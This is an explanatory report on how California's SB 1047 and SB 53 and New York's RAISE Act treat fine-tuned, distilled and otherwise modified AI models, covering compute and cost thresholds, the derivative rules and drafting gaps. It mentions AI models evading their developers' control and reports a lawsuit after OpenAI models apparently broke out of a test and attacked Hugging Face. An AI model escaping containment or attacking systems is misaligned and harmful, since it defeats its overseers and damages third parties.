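# How California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act treat fine-tuned and modified AI models

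## The three bills and the terms they turn on

SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act are American state bills written to regulate the largest and most expensive AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. SB 53 took effect in California on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three bills address catastrophic risks, including weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. Other laws cover privacy, bias and deepfakes.

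Any law of this kind has to settle who has duties, and for what, when an altered model does great harm. One company (the original developer) trains the model, and someone else (the modifier) alters it and uses the altered version. The original developer built nearly everything the model can do but may never have heard of the modifier, who may have spent a few hundred dollars on a change that removed the safeguards. Legislators can put the duties on the original developer, the modifier or both, and they can also decide that small alterations don't matter until they add up to building a new model. Which of these they have chosen depends on a few technical terms and one number.

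### What it means to train a model, and to alter one

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill's text as reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, defines a weight as "a numerical parameter in an artificial intelligence model that is adjusted through training". SB 53 uses almost the same wording.

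A model's weights start out random, and training sets them. The developer's computers feed the model text in pieces called tokens (a token is a word or part of one), compare the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjust each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of tokens, the model can write, translate and program. This first long run is called pre-training, and it produces a base for further work. In this report, "base model" means any existing model that someone goes on to modify.

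Fine-tuning is further, smaller-scale training that adjusts the weights of a model that already works. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on clinical notes, while a malicious user might fine-tune one on examples of compliance with dangerous requests until it stops refusing them. SB 1047 defined fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights by exposing it to additional data. The bill also used a much broader term, "post-training modification", which included giving a model access to tools, removing its safeguards and combining it with other software. Some of these changes don't alter the weights.

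In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own many attempts at a task, such as writing a proof or a piece of code. A program, another model or a person scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers once used this method mainly to make chatbots polite and helpful. They now also use it to teach models to reason through long problems, and it can take a great deal of computing.

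Distillation means training one model (the "student"), usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a stronger one (the "teacher"). The student's developer needs a large supply of the teacher's answers but no access to its weights. The student can gain much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the computing, which makes distillation a difficult case for any law that measures models by how much computing went into them. New York's legislators wrote a clause on distillation and later removed it.

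An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and alter. Once the weights are released, the original developer can't take them back, see who is changing them or switch off the copies. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers has much more control, even if it lets customers fine-tune. Customers upload their data and the company runs the training, so it can inspect the data and close accounts. SB 53's definition of "deploy" seems to cover both arrangements. In the text given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer deploys a model by making it available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software".

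### Counting operations

All three bills use a threshold of 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros) operations, the single arithmetic steps that computers perform during training. Engineers abbreviate "floating-point operations" as FLOP, and they use nearly the same letters for operations per second, which is a speed. The thresholds for models are totals, but SB 1047 also used a speed in its definition of a computing cluster, which required a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. In practice it would take a good deal longer, since no real cluster runs at its theoretical maximum.

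A developer can work out its own total from its records. Outsiders usually have to estimate, and they use a simple rule:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Passing a token through the model takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to change each weight takes about 4 more. The rule ignores some computation, notably the extra work of handling very long inputs, so the second digit of its estimates is unreliable.

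Training a model with 50 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens of text takes an estimated 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations, about a tenth of the 10^26 threshold. To reach the threshold, the developer would have to train the same model on about 333 trillion tokens, or train a model with about 556 billion parameters on the same 30 trillion tokens.

This formula includes only active parameters. Many current models consist of a large number of sub-networks and use only a few of them for any given token. If such a model has 500 billion parameters and uses 50 billion of them for each token, the estimate is still 9 × 10^24.

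Suppose a modifier fine-tunes the 50-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens, which is a lot of text for fine-tuning. That takes 3 × 10^21 operations, one three-thousandth of what the original developer used. The modifier would have to do this more than 30,000 times to reach the 10^26 threshold alone. Whether the modified model is regulated therefore depends almost entirely on whose computing counts. If a modifier inherits the base model's total, even brief fine-tuning of a model already over the threshold produces a regulated model. If only the modifier's own operations count, hardly any modifier will come near the threshold. SB 1047 gave fine-tuning a separate, lower threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost test, while SB 53 adds later training to the original run in a single total.

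The rule of thumb works less well for the other two kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to write attempts to be scored, which takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token. This adds a third to the estimate if every attempt is used in training, and more if the developer discards most of them. In distillation, the formula gives the right figure for the student but leaves out the computing that went into the teacher, the model that wrote the training text. For a student with 5 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, it gives 3 × 10^22 operations.

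### Who had duties, and over what harm

SB 1047 put its duties on the developer of a "covered model", one above its thresholds of computing and cost. Those duties reached further, to "covered model derivatives", the bill's term for copies and modified versions that were not new covered models in their own right. The harm in question was "critical harm", and the definition had four parts:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
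- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does what would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other grave harms of comparable severity

A harm counted even if the model or its derivative had only "materially enabled" it. A developer had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it.

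SB 53 uses different terms and imposes lighter requirements. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is one that its developer trained on broad data, for general use and adaptable to many tasks. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties.

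These companies have to manage "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

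SB 1047 would have required developers to take care to prevent critical harm, while SB 53 requires companies to assess catastrophic risk and write about it. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a plan for managing such risks and follow it, and every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model and report serious incidents. A company does not violate SB 53 merely because its model contributes to a disaster. In the act's findings, the legislature said that its aim was transparency and that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care". Most of those who modify models are smaller companies or work behind the frontier, and the legislature acknowledged that models from both groups may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

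The RAISE Act was originally much closer to SB 1047. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 still required yearly outside audits and prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The March 2026 amendments removed both provisions and adopted SB 53's definitions nearly word for word. New York kept some features of its own, including an exemption for accredited colleges and universities in the state that do academic research.

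Neither surviving law does much to settle who pays for damage. The New York act gives private parties no right to sue, according to another law firm, Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state attorney general can seek penalties for failures such as a missing report or a false statement, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Claims over the harm itself have to rely on older, more general law. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 after the company's models broke out of a test and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, alleging a public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law.

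### From a veto to two statutes

| Bill | Authors | Dates | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | State Senator Scott Wiener | Introduced 7 February 2024; vetoed 29 September 2024 | Never became law |
| SB 53 (California) | State Senator Scott Wiener | Introduced 7 January 2025; signed 29 September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Assemblymember Alex Bores, State Senator Andrew Gounardes | Passed June 2025; signed 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |

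Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of where people used them. He also convened a group of experts to advise on what should replace it. In July 2025, Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025) that he was expanding his second bill, SB 53, into a disclosure law along the lines they had recommended. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists votes of 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate. Newsom signed the bill exactly one year after his veto. In New York, Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after legislators had agreed to amend it.

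As of early December 2026, no federal statute or court ruling appears to have displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act. In California, Newsom ordered state agencies in September to develop new safety rules, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November his advisers proposed, among other changes, cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. SB 53 originally set the deadline at 15 days, so that part of the act was evidently unchanged. Legislators could not propose new bills until 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The federal threat is preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 directed the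 attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A White House framework followed in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that some state AI laws are already preempted. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) observes. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination in court, but Colorado replaced that law before any ruling. The most relevant bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that it covers developers who train models above 10^26 operations. It would also bar states from imposing "new substantive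 obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. One of the two members, Representative Lori Trahan, proposed in November to let stricter state laws stand. Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law when Keith (2026) reported on the debate on 2 December in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

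## How SB 1047's rule for derivatives changed between February and August 2024

The California Legislature amended SB 1047 ten times in 2024, five times in each house. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the Assembly's versions to 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. Three rounds of amendments changed the rule for modified models: Senator Wiener's in early June, an Assembly committee's later that month, and Wiener's again in August. Nobody had yet trained a model that the bill would have covered, so the drafters were writing rules for modifying future models. The committee put the most advanced models of the day at roughly a tenth of 10^26 operations.

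### February to May: no limit on what counted as a derivative

The first version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), introduced on 7 February, applied the term "derivative model" to any model derived from another, including modified copies, unmodified copies and combinations of a model with other software. It excluded only "an entirely independently trained artificial intelligence model".

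Most of the bill's duties fell on the developer of a model that was not a derivative. Before training, that developer had to determine whether it could rule out "hazardous capabilities", the early drafts' term for a model's ability to enable the disasters the bill listed. If it couldn't, it had to secure the model against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. A company that fine-tuned someone else's model had none of these duties. The definition of "developer" also excluded "an application developer using sourced models", which describes many of those who modify models fairly well.

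The original developer, however, had duties covering other people's modifications. Before releasing a model that it had not found safe, it needed reasonable safeguards to stop anyone from causing critical harm with the model or a derivative, or from using the model to create a harmful derivative. It also had to set reasonable requirements for the developers of derivatives. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. A capability counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, describes the same arrangement. The California Legislature's version of 8 April did not change the definition of a derivative.

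The word "entirely" caused a problem, because a model that started from someone else's weights was not entirely independently trained, however much training followed. Suppose one company releases the weights of a model trained with 10^26 operations, and a second company trains that model for another 10^27. The second company has supplied about 91 percent of the computing. Under the bill's wording, its model is still a derivative, and the first company has to guard against what people do with it. The second company escapes the duties it would have had if it had spent the same 10^27 operations on a model of its own. A court might have refused to call such a model a derivative, but only by reading the exception generously.

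In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a June 2024 post, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the biggest issue with the early version was that anyone who released open weights was potentially fully liable for unrelated future models that others trained on top of them. Mowshowitz, who wanted a stronger bill, had already suggested much the same fix that Wiener adopted.

The Senate passed the bill with this fault still in it. Orrick (2024), a law firm, dates the vote to 21 May.

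### 5 June: a quarter of the original training

Wiener's first repair came two weeks later. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as amended on 5 June, added a second exception to the definition. A model was no longer a derivative if someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the operations used to train the original:

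modifier's threshold = 0.25 × operations used to train the base model

The threshold was 2.5 × 10^25 operations for a base model trained with 10^26, and 10^26 for one trained with 4 × 10^26. The fine-tuning run calculated earlier, at 3 × 10^21 operations, is less than 1/8,000 of the lower threshold.

*California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, by the legislation-tracking firm MultiState, reports that Wiener made the June amendments to address industry groups' concerns, including those about derivative models. Mowshowitz explained that the 25 percent threshold was meant to make whoever had done most of the work bear the consequences. He objected to the view that any fine-tuning should end the original developer's responsibility. He thought that would amount to having no rules for open models, because their safety precautions are trivial to undo.

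Modifiers can apply a percentage rule only if they know how much compute was used to train the original model. The amendments therefore required an original developer that gave others access in a form that allowed fine-tuning to tell them enough to determine whether they had passed the 25 percent mark. The developer could disclose either the total or a quarter of it, but each figure reveals the other. Developers of open-weight models don't know most of the people who modify their models, so in practice they would have had to publish the number. That would have been a significant concession for some companies. The Assembly committee, for example, had to rely on leaked specifications when it wanted to discuss how OpenAI had trained GPT-4.

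The new rule defined when a model stopped being a derivative, but it didn't say whether the original training counted toward the modified model's total. A "covered model" was still one that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of more than $100 million (a cost test that Wiener added in the same amendments). If a modifier uses 3 × 10^25 operations on a base model of 10^26, that is 30 percent of the original training, above the one-quarter threshold, so the result is not a derivative. If the original training counts, the total is 1.3 × 10^26 and the model passes the computing test. If only the modifier's operations count, the model is far below 10^26 and belongs to neither category. The original developer is then no longer responsible for it as a derivative, and the modifier has no duties either. This ambiguity mattered only for base models below 4 × 10^26 operations, because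 for larger ones a quarter of the original training was already at least 10^26.

The 5 June text also kept the old exclusion for application developers using sourced models, so a company that modified a model could have passed the 25 percent threshold and still argued that it was not a "developer".

The rule had the opposite fault for very large base models. If a base model had been trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, someone could train it further with almost 10^26 more, nearly enough to train a covered model from scratch, and the original developer would still have been responsible for the result.

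Mowshowitz called the 25 percent rule "a big improvement" but saw smaller problems. He wanted the text to make clear that "fine-tuning" included large additional training runs similar to pre-training. The bill's definition probably covered these already, since it defined fine-tuning as training with new data after the initial training had finished. He also expected some corner cases and was willing to negotiate over the percentage.

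The June amendments narrowed two other duties that had worried people who release open weights. The February text defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the model and all its derivatives on every computer in the custody or control of "a person", without specifying which person. The June text replaced "a person" with the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. It also limited the original developer's reports of safety incidents to its own model and the derivatives under its control. Mowshowitz thought both changes only spelled out what the bill had always intended, but he was still unhappy with the result because nobody can shut down an open-weight model once copies are circulating.

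### The committee's fixed number

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill on 18 June and proposed to change the rule again. Its *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) contains the amendments, which replaced the 25 percent threshold with a fixed number of operations. A covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became a new covered model. A copy that had received less fine-tuning was a "covered model derivative", the term the bill kept from then on.

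| Operations used to train the base model | Modifier's threshold, 5 June text | Modifier's threshold, committee amendments |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 4 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 |

Not much changed for the smallest covered models. For the larger ones, responsibility passed to the modifier much earlier.

The committee also rewrote the definition of "developer". The old definition covered anyone who created, owned or had responsibility for a model, but excluded certain businesses, including computing clusters. The committee asked whether OpenAI would cease to be a developer if it bought a cluster and trained its next model there. The new definition covered whoever performed the initial training of a covered model, either from scratch or by fine-tuning an existing covered model with enough computing. This resolved the problem of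 models that belonged to neither category. A modifier who reached 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of a new covered model, however much computing had gone into the base model, and could no longer claim to be only building an application.

A fixed number also made the information duty unnecessary, since a modifier could now tell from its own records whether it met the threshold. The committee deleted the 25 percent clause that the duty referred to.

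The committee gave no reason for the figure of 3 × 10^25 operations when it discussed the threshold. It described the figure as nearly a third of the computing used to train the original model, which is true only if that model took close to 10^26 operations. A fairly natural guess is that the figure is 25 percent, the old threshold, of the computing for the smallest covered model, rounded up from 2.5 × 10^25.

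The committee wasn't confident in its threshold of 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuned models. It doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much retraining, and it expected evidence to emerge on how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe. So it let the Frontier Model Division, a new state regulator that the bill would have created, change both this threshold and the 10^26 threshold for new models from 2027. The division's regulations had to reflect technological developments, the scientific literature and accepted standards, and to target the models that posed the greatest risk. If the division adopted no regulation, the original thresholds would stay in force.

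The division could not change the $100 million cost test for newly trained models. Fine-tuned models had no cost test, so the bill did not limit how far the division could lower the fine-tuning threshold. The committee had observed that fine-tuning takes far less computing than initial training, which supported a lower threshold. A small company that modified open-weight models was safe from the bill's requirements in 2024 but had no guarantee that it still would be in 2027.

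By July the bill included the fixed compute threshold. According to Foley & Lardner (2024), another law firm, the amended text counted three kinds of copies as derivatives: unmodified copies, copies with modifications other than fine-tuning, and copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations.

### The loophole for copies

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found another fault, which had been in the bill since February. An unmodified copy of a model counted as a derivative, even if it belonged to the original developer, and derivatives were exempt from most of the requirements. The committee pointed out that a developer could train a model, copy it unchanged to different hardware, and claim that the copy was exempt.

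This probably wouldn't have worked as well as the committee feared. Under the 5 June text, the developer of the "nonderivative version" had to put safeguards in place before anyone began commercial or widespread use of a covered model, and those safeguards had to cover derivatives too. A developer that released only the copy would still have trained the original, so the state could have argued that the duties still applied. But there was no good reason to leave this open to argument, because the exemption was meant for people who modified other companies' models, not for companies that duplicated their own.

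The committee solved this by applying the duties to "covered models and covered model derivatives" together and making the developer responsible for both. An unmodified copy was still a derivative, but that no longer exempted it from anything important. The committee limited some duties to derivatives that the developer controlled. The shutdown requirement, for example, covered a company's own copies but not those that other people had downloaded.

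### August: $10 million, and only the modifier's own computing

Wiener announced his last major amendments on 15 August. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the changes weakened the bill while making it more likely to pass the Assembly. The amendments dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division and gave its power over the thresholds to the state's existing Government Operations Agency.

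Two of the changes concerned those who modify models. Nathan Calvin explains the reasons for both in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He wrote as an advocate, since he was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, but the bill's text supports most of his account.

The first change gave fine-tuned models a separate cost test. In the California Legislature's final version, the fine-tuning had to use at least 3 × 10^25 operations and also cost more than $10 million at average market prices for cloud computing when it began. The agency could still change the number of operations from 2027, but not the dollar amount, which would rise only with inflation. Calvin presented this as a protection for the open-source ecosystem because cheaper fine-tuning runs would never create obligations, whatever the agency did. He didn't explain the choice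 of $10 million, which is a tenth of the cost threshold for new models.

The cost test would have made no difference at 2024 prices. Mowshowitz had cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that 10^26 operations cost $70 million to $110 million, depending on the chips. At those prices, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $21 million to $33 million, so anyone who reached the computing threshold had already spent more than $10 million. The cost test did limit the effect the agency could have by lowering that threshold later. Since $10 million bought 0.9 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^25 operations, the agency could have cut the threshold to somewhere between a third and a half of its original level before the cost test became the stricter requirement. As computing got cheaper, $10 million would have bought more operations, so that lower limit would have risen.

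The second change dealt with models that several parties fine-tune in turn. Suppose one modifier fine-tunes a covered model with 2.5 × 10^25 operations and releases the result, and another adds 10^25 more. Their total of 3.5 × 10^25 is over the threshold, although neither reached it alone. The June wording covered a model "created by fine-tuning a covered model" with enough computing power, but left it unclear whether earlier parties' fine-tuning counted. If it did, the second modifier could have become a developer, with all the duties that involved, through a run well below the threshold. It might not have known this because, as Calvin noted, an open model may have received an unknown amount of fine-tuning before its release. As with the 25 percent rule, a modifier's duties would have depended on other people's records, but this time the bill contained no information duty to help.

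Under the August amendments, a modifier had obligations only if its own fine-tuning exceeded the threshold. The final definition of a developer includes a person who fine-tunes "an existing covered model or covered model derivative" using more than the specified amount of computing power and at more than the specified cost. Because the definition includes derivatives, each modifier's fine-tuning can be counted separately. In the example, neither modifier becomes a developer, and the company that trained the base model keeps its duties.

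This would have let companies avoid the rule by splitting a large run among themselves. Calvin answered that common-law standards would prevent people from coordinating their runs to evade the threshold, but he named no doctrine or case. His answer also applied only to people working together. If strangers had fine-tuned the same open-weight model one after another, each staying below the threshold, none would have become its developer, however large the total grew.

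## When a fine-tuned model became a new covered model under SB 1047's final text

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version both houses had passed by the end of August 2024, sorted modified models into two groups. A modifier who fine-tuned a covered model heavily enough became the developer of a new covered model, while lighter changes produced a derivative that remained the original developer's responsibility. The four definitions that set out this distinction are not entirely consistent, and because Newsom vetoed the bill, no court had to decide how to read them.

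### The definitions as a procedure

A model counted as a "covered model" if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A model created by fine-tuning a covered model also counted if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

SB 1047 defined "fine-tuning" more narrowly than usual. The term meant using "additional data" to change the weights of a model that was already covered, or of a derivative of one. Further training of any smaller model did not count as fine-tuning under the bill.

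A "covered model derivative" was any of these:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning", such as access to new tools
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned within certain limits
- a copy combined with other software

SB 1047 defined a "developer" as the person who performed the "initial training" of a covered model. A person could also become a developer by fine-tuning a covered model or a derivative of one, if the fine-tuning exceeded both the computing and cost thresholds.

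Put together, the definitions give a modifier four questions to answer in order:

1. Is the base a covered model, or a derivative of one? If not, the fine-tuning rule doesn't apply, and the altered model is covered only if it passes the test for newly trained models.
2. Did the modifier adjust the weights by exposing the model to additional data? If not, the result is a derivative.
3. Did this modifier's own fine-tuning use at least 3 × 10^25 operations? If not, the result is a derivative.
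4. Did that fine-tuning cost more than $10 million? If not, the result is a derivative. If so, it is a new covered model and the modifier is its developer.

The answers to the last two questions follow the sponsors' intention. The wording of the derivative clause is another matter.

Training a model with 556 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes just over 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning it on 10 billion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10^22 operations, roughly a thousandth of the 3 × 10^25 threshold. To reach the threshold, a modifier would need about 9 trillion tokens, nearly a third of what the original developer used. Very few companies would do this to someone else's model, and they would normally need its weights. Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047* (2024), a summary by a group that supported the bill, accordingly described the fine-tuning rule as mostly relevant to open-source models.

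The rule also applied to original developers. If a company fine-tuned its own covered model with 4 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of $40 million, it created a second covered model and had to meet the bill's requirements for that one too.

### The price of 10^18 operations

Both cost tests counted only the price of computing, not salaries or data. The developer had to multiply the amount of computing by the average market price of cloud computing at the start of the run. A company that owned its chips had to use this price too, regardless of what it had paid. Developers made this calculation themselves, and the bill required only that their assessment be reasonable.

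The numbers are easiest to follow as a price per 10^18 operations. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, it takes 2,500 seconds, or about 42 minutes, to perform 10^18. At $1.44 an hour, that costs $1. This is a realistic price for 2024, since Jack Clark's estimate for 10^26 operations works out to between $0.70 and $1.10 per 10^18.

cost = price per 10^18 operations × number of operations / 10^18

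At $1 per 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations cost $100 million and 3 × 10^25 cost $30 million. At this price, a new model that passes the computing test also passes the cost test, and a modifier who reaches the fine-tuning threshold has spent three times the $10 million minimum.

For new models, the cost test is stricter than the compute test when compute costs less than $1 per 10^18 operations. For fine-tuned models, it is stricter only below about 33 cents, the price at which 3 × 10^25 operations cost $10 million.

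| Price per 10^18 operations | Cost of 10^26 | Operations needed for a new model to be covered | Cost of 3 × 10^25 | Operations needed for a fine-tuned model to be covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $100 million | 10^26 | $30 million | 3 × 10^25 |
| $0.50 | $50 million | 2 × 10^26 | $15 million | 3 × 10^25 |
| $0.33 | $33 million | 3 × 10^26 | $10 million | 3 × 10^25 |
| $0.20 | $20 million | 5 × 10^26 | $6 million | 5 × 10^25 |
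| $0.10 | $10 million | 10^27 | $3 million | 10^26 |

As the price of computing falls from $1 to 33 cents, developers of new models can use more computing without being covered, but the threshold for modifiers stays the same. At $1, a modifier becomes a developer by using 30 percent of the computing that a new covered model needs. At 50 cents, the share is 15 percent. At 33 cents it is 10 percent, and it stays there at lower prices because both thresholds rise together.

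The cost threshold also depends on computing prices at the start of training. A base model that cost $110 million at those prices would stay above the threshold even if computing later became cheaper. If another company trained an equally capable model a few years later for $50 million, neither that company nor anyone who modified its model would have duties under the bill, even though the two models might be equally dangerous.

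In *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz was "very confident" that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by January 2027, and presumed that 3 × 10^25 would cost less than $10 million. The second prediction would come true only if prices fell 52 to 70 percent from Clark's figures in about two and a half years.

### What the agency could change from 2027

The bill required the Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating both computing thresholds (initially 10^26 operations for new models and 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning) by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve the regulations. The agency had to consider how much computing had gone into covered models that seemed reasonably likely to cause critical harm, similar federal thresholds, and the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government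 bodies.

The agency could not change the $100 million and $10 million figures, but they would have been adjusted for inflation each year, which would have slightly changed the arithmetic. After a year of 3 percent inflation, for example, the $10 million minimum would have risen to $10.3 million and become the stricter test at about 34 cents instead of 33.

The agency's practical power to change the thresholds depended on the price of computing. At 25 cents per 10^18 operations, $10 million buys 4 × 10^25 operations. Lowering the fine-tuning threshold from 3 × 10^25 would then have had no effect, because a modifier who used less than 4 × 10^25 would still have spent too little to meet the cost test. Raising it above 4 × 10^25 would have exempted some modifiers. Mowshowitz concluded that the agency could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which was correct if prices fell as far as he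 expected.

A change to the 10^26 threshold would also have affected people who modified older models, because the definition that applied from 2027 made no exception for existing models. If the agency had raised the threshold to 5 × 10^26, a base model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations in 2025 would no longer have been covered, so a model fine-tuned from it could no longer have qualified as a new covered model under the fine-tuning part of the definition.

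### The gap in the derivative clause

The clause on fine-tuned derivatives contained what looks like a drafting mistake. It covered a copy whose fine-tuning used an amount of computing "not exceeding" 3 × 10^25 operations and had a cost that "exceeds ten million dollars". Read literally, the clause made a fine-tuned copy a derivative only if it met both conditions.

At $1 per 10^18 operations, only fine-tuning that used more than 10^25 operations but no more than 3 × 10^25 fits that description. Someone who spends a few hundred dollars removing a model's safeguards has created neither a derivative nor a new covered model. Below 33 cents per 10^18 operations, no fine-tuning fits, because even 3 × 10^25 operations would cost less than $10 million. If prices had fallen as Mowshowitz expected, no fine-tuning would have met this part of the definition by 2027 unless the agency raised the threshold.

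| Operations used in fine-tuning | Price per 10^18 | Cost | Sponsors' reading | Literal reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10^22 | $1.00 | $33,000 | Derivative | Neither |
| 2 × 10^25 | $1.00 | $20 million | Derivative | Derivative |
| 4 × 10^25 | $1.00 | $40 million | New covered model | New covered model |
| 4 × 10^25 | $0.20 | $8 million | Derivative | Neither |

The bill's history suggests how this happened. The July version that Foley & Lardner described had no cost condition for fine-tuned copies, only the limit of 3 × 10^25 operations. In August, Wiener added the $10 million test to the definition of a covered model, and someone evidently copied the same words into the definition of a derivative. But a fine-tuned model falls short of being a new covered model if it misses either threshold, and the drafters negated only the computing condition. They should have written something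 like "a quantity of computing power not exceeding 3 × 10^25 operations, or costing $10 million or less". The faulty wording was already in the text of 22 August, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), and nobody corrected it before the final votes.

The same definitions show other signs of haste. Fine-tuning with exactly 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of $30 million, produced both a covered model and a derivative. The modifier was not a developer, because becoming one required more operations than that. No real run would use exactly that number, but careful drafting would have avoided the overlap. The bill also adjusted the $10 million in the definition of a covered model for inflation, but not the $10 million in the definition of a derivative.

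The gap was potentially serious because the original developer's duties applied to covered models and covered model derivatives. If a cheaply fine-tuned copy was neither, those duties arguably did not apply to the most likely kind of dangerous modification.

Supporters of the bill read it differently. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, apparently written for the sponsors, defines a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model, and says that a person who fine-tunes with less than $10 million of computing is not a developer and has no obligations. In a clause-by-clause review of the bill, Mowshowitz likewise wrote that the original developer stayed responsible if the fine-tuning fell below either the cost or the computing threshold.

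Legal commentary from the time offers little help. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech wrote that fine-tuned derivatives needed *at least* 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million, which are the conditions for a new covered model. Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) gave the thresholds for covered models correctly but described the Government Operations Agency as part of the federal government. No published commentary seems to have pointed out the gap. Lawyers wrote these quick summaries for clients when the bill might never have become law, so their silence is weak evidence that the clause was sound.

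A court would probably have sided with the sponsors. The bill instructed courts to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes", and it's hard to think of a purpose served by holding a developer responsible for unmodified copies and $20 million fine-tuning runs but not for a $33,000 run. Other provisions also imply that small modifications count. Developers would have had to test for the risks of post-training modifications, a term that included fine-tuning of any size and the removal of safeguards.

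A court could also have closed the gap using other parts of the definitions, though both readings would have been too broad. It could have called a lightly fine-tuned model a covered model in its own right, because the model's abilities still come from more than 10^26 operations of training. But then every derivative would be a covered model, and the bill would not have needed a second category. The court could instead have treated the fine-tuned model as a copy "combined with other software", since a model needs other software to run. Even the most heavily fine-tuned models would then count as derivatives.

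The literal reading had some chance of succeeding in court. A developer facing a penalty of up to 10 percent of its model's computing cost, or at least $10 million, could have argued that a court shouldn't extend a definition to conduct its words leave out. The legislature could have prevented this argument by amending a few words in 2025.

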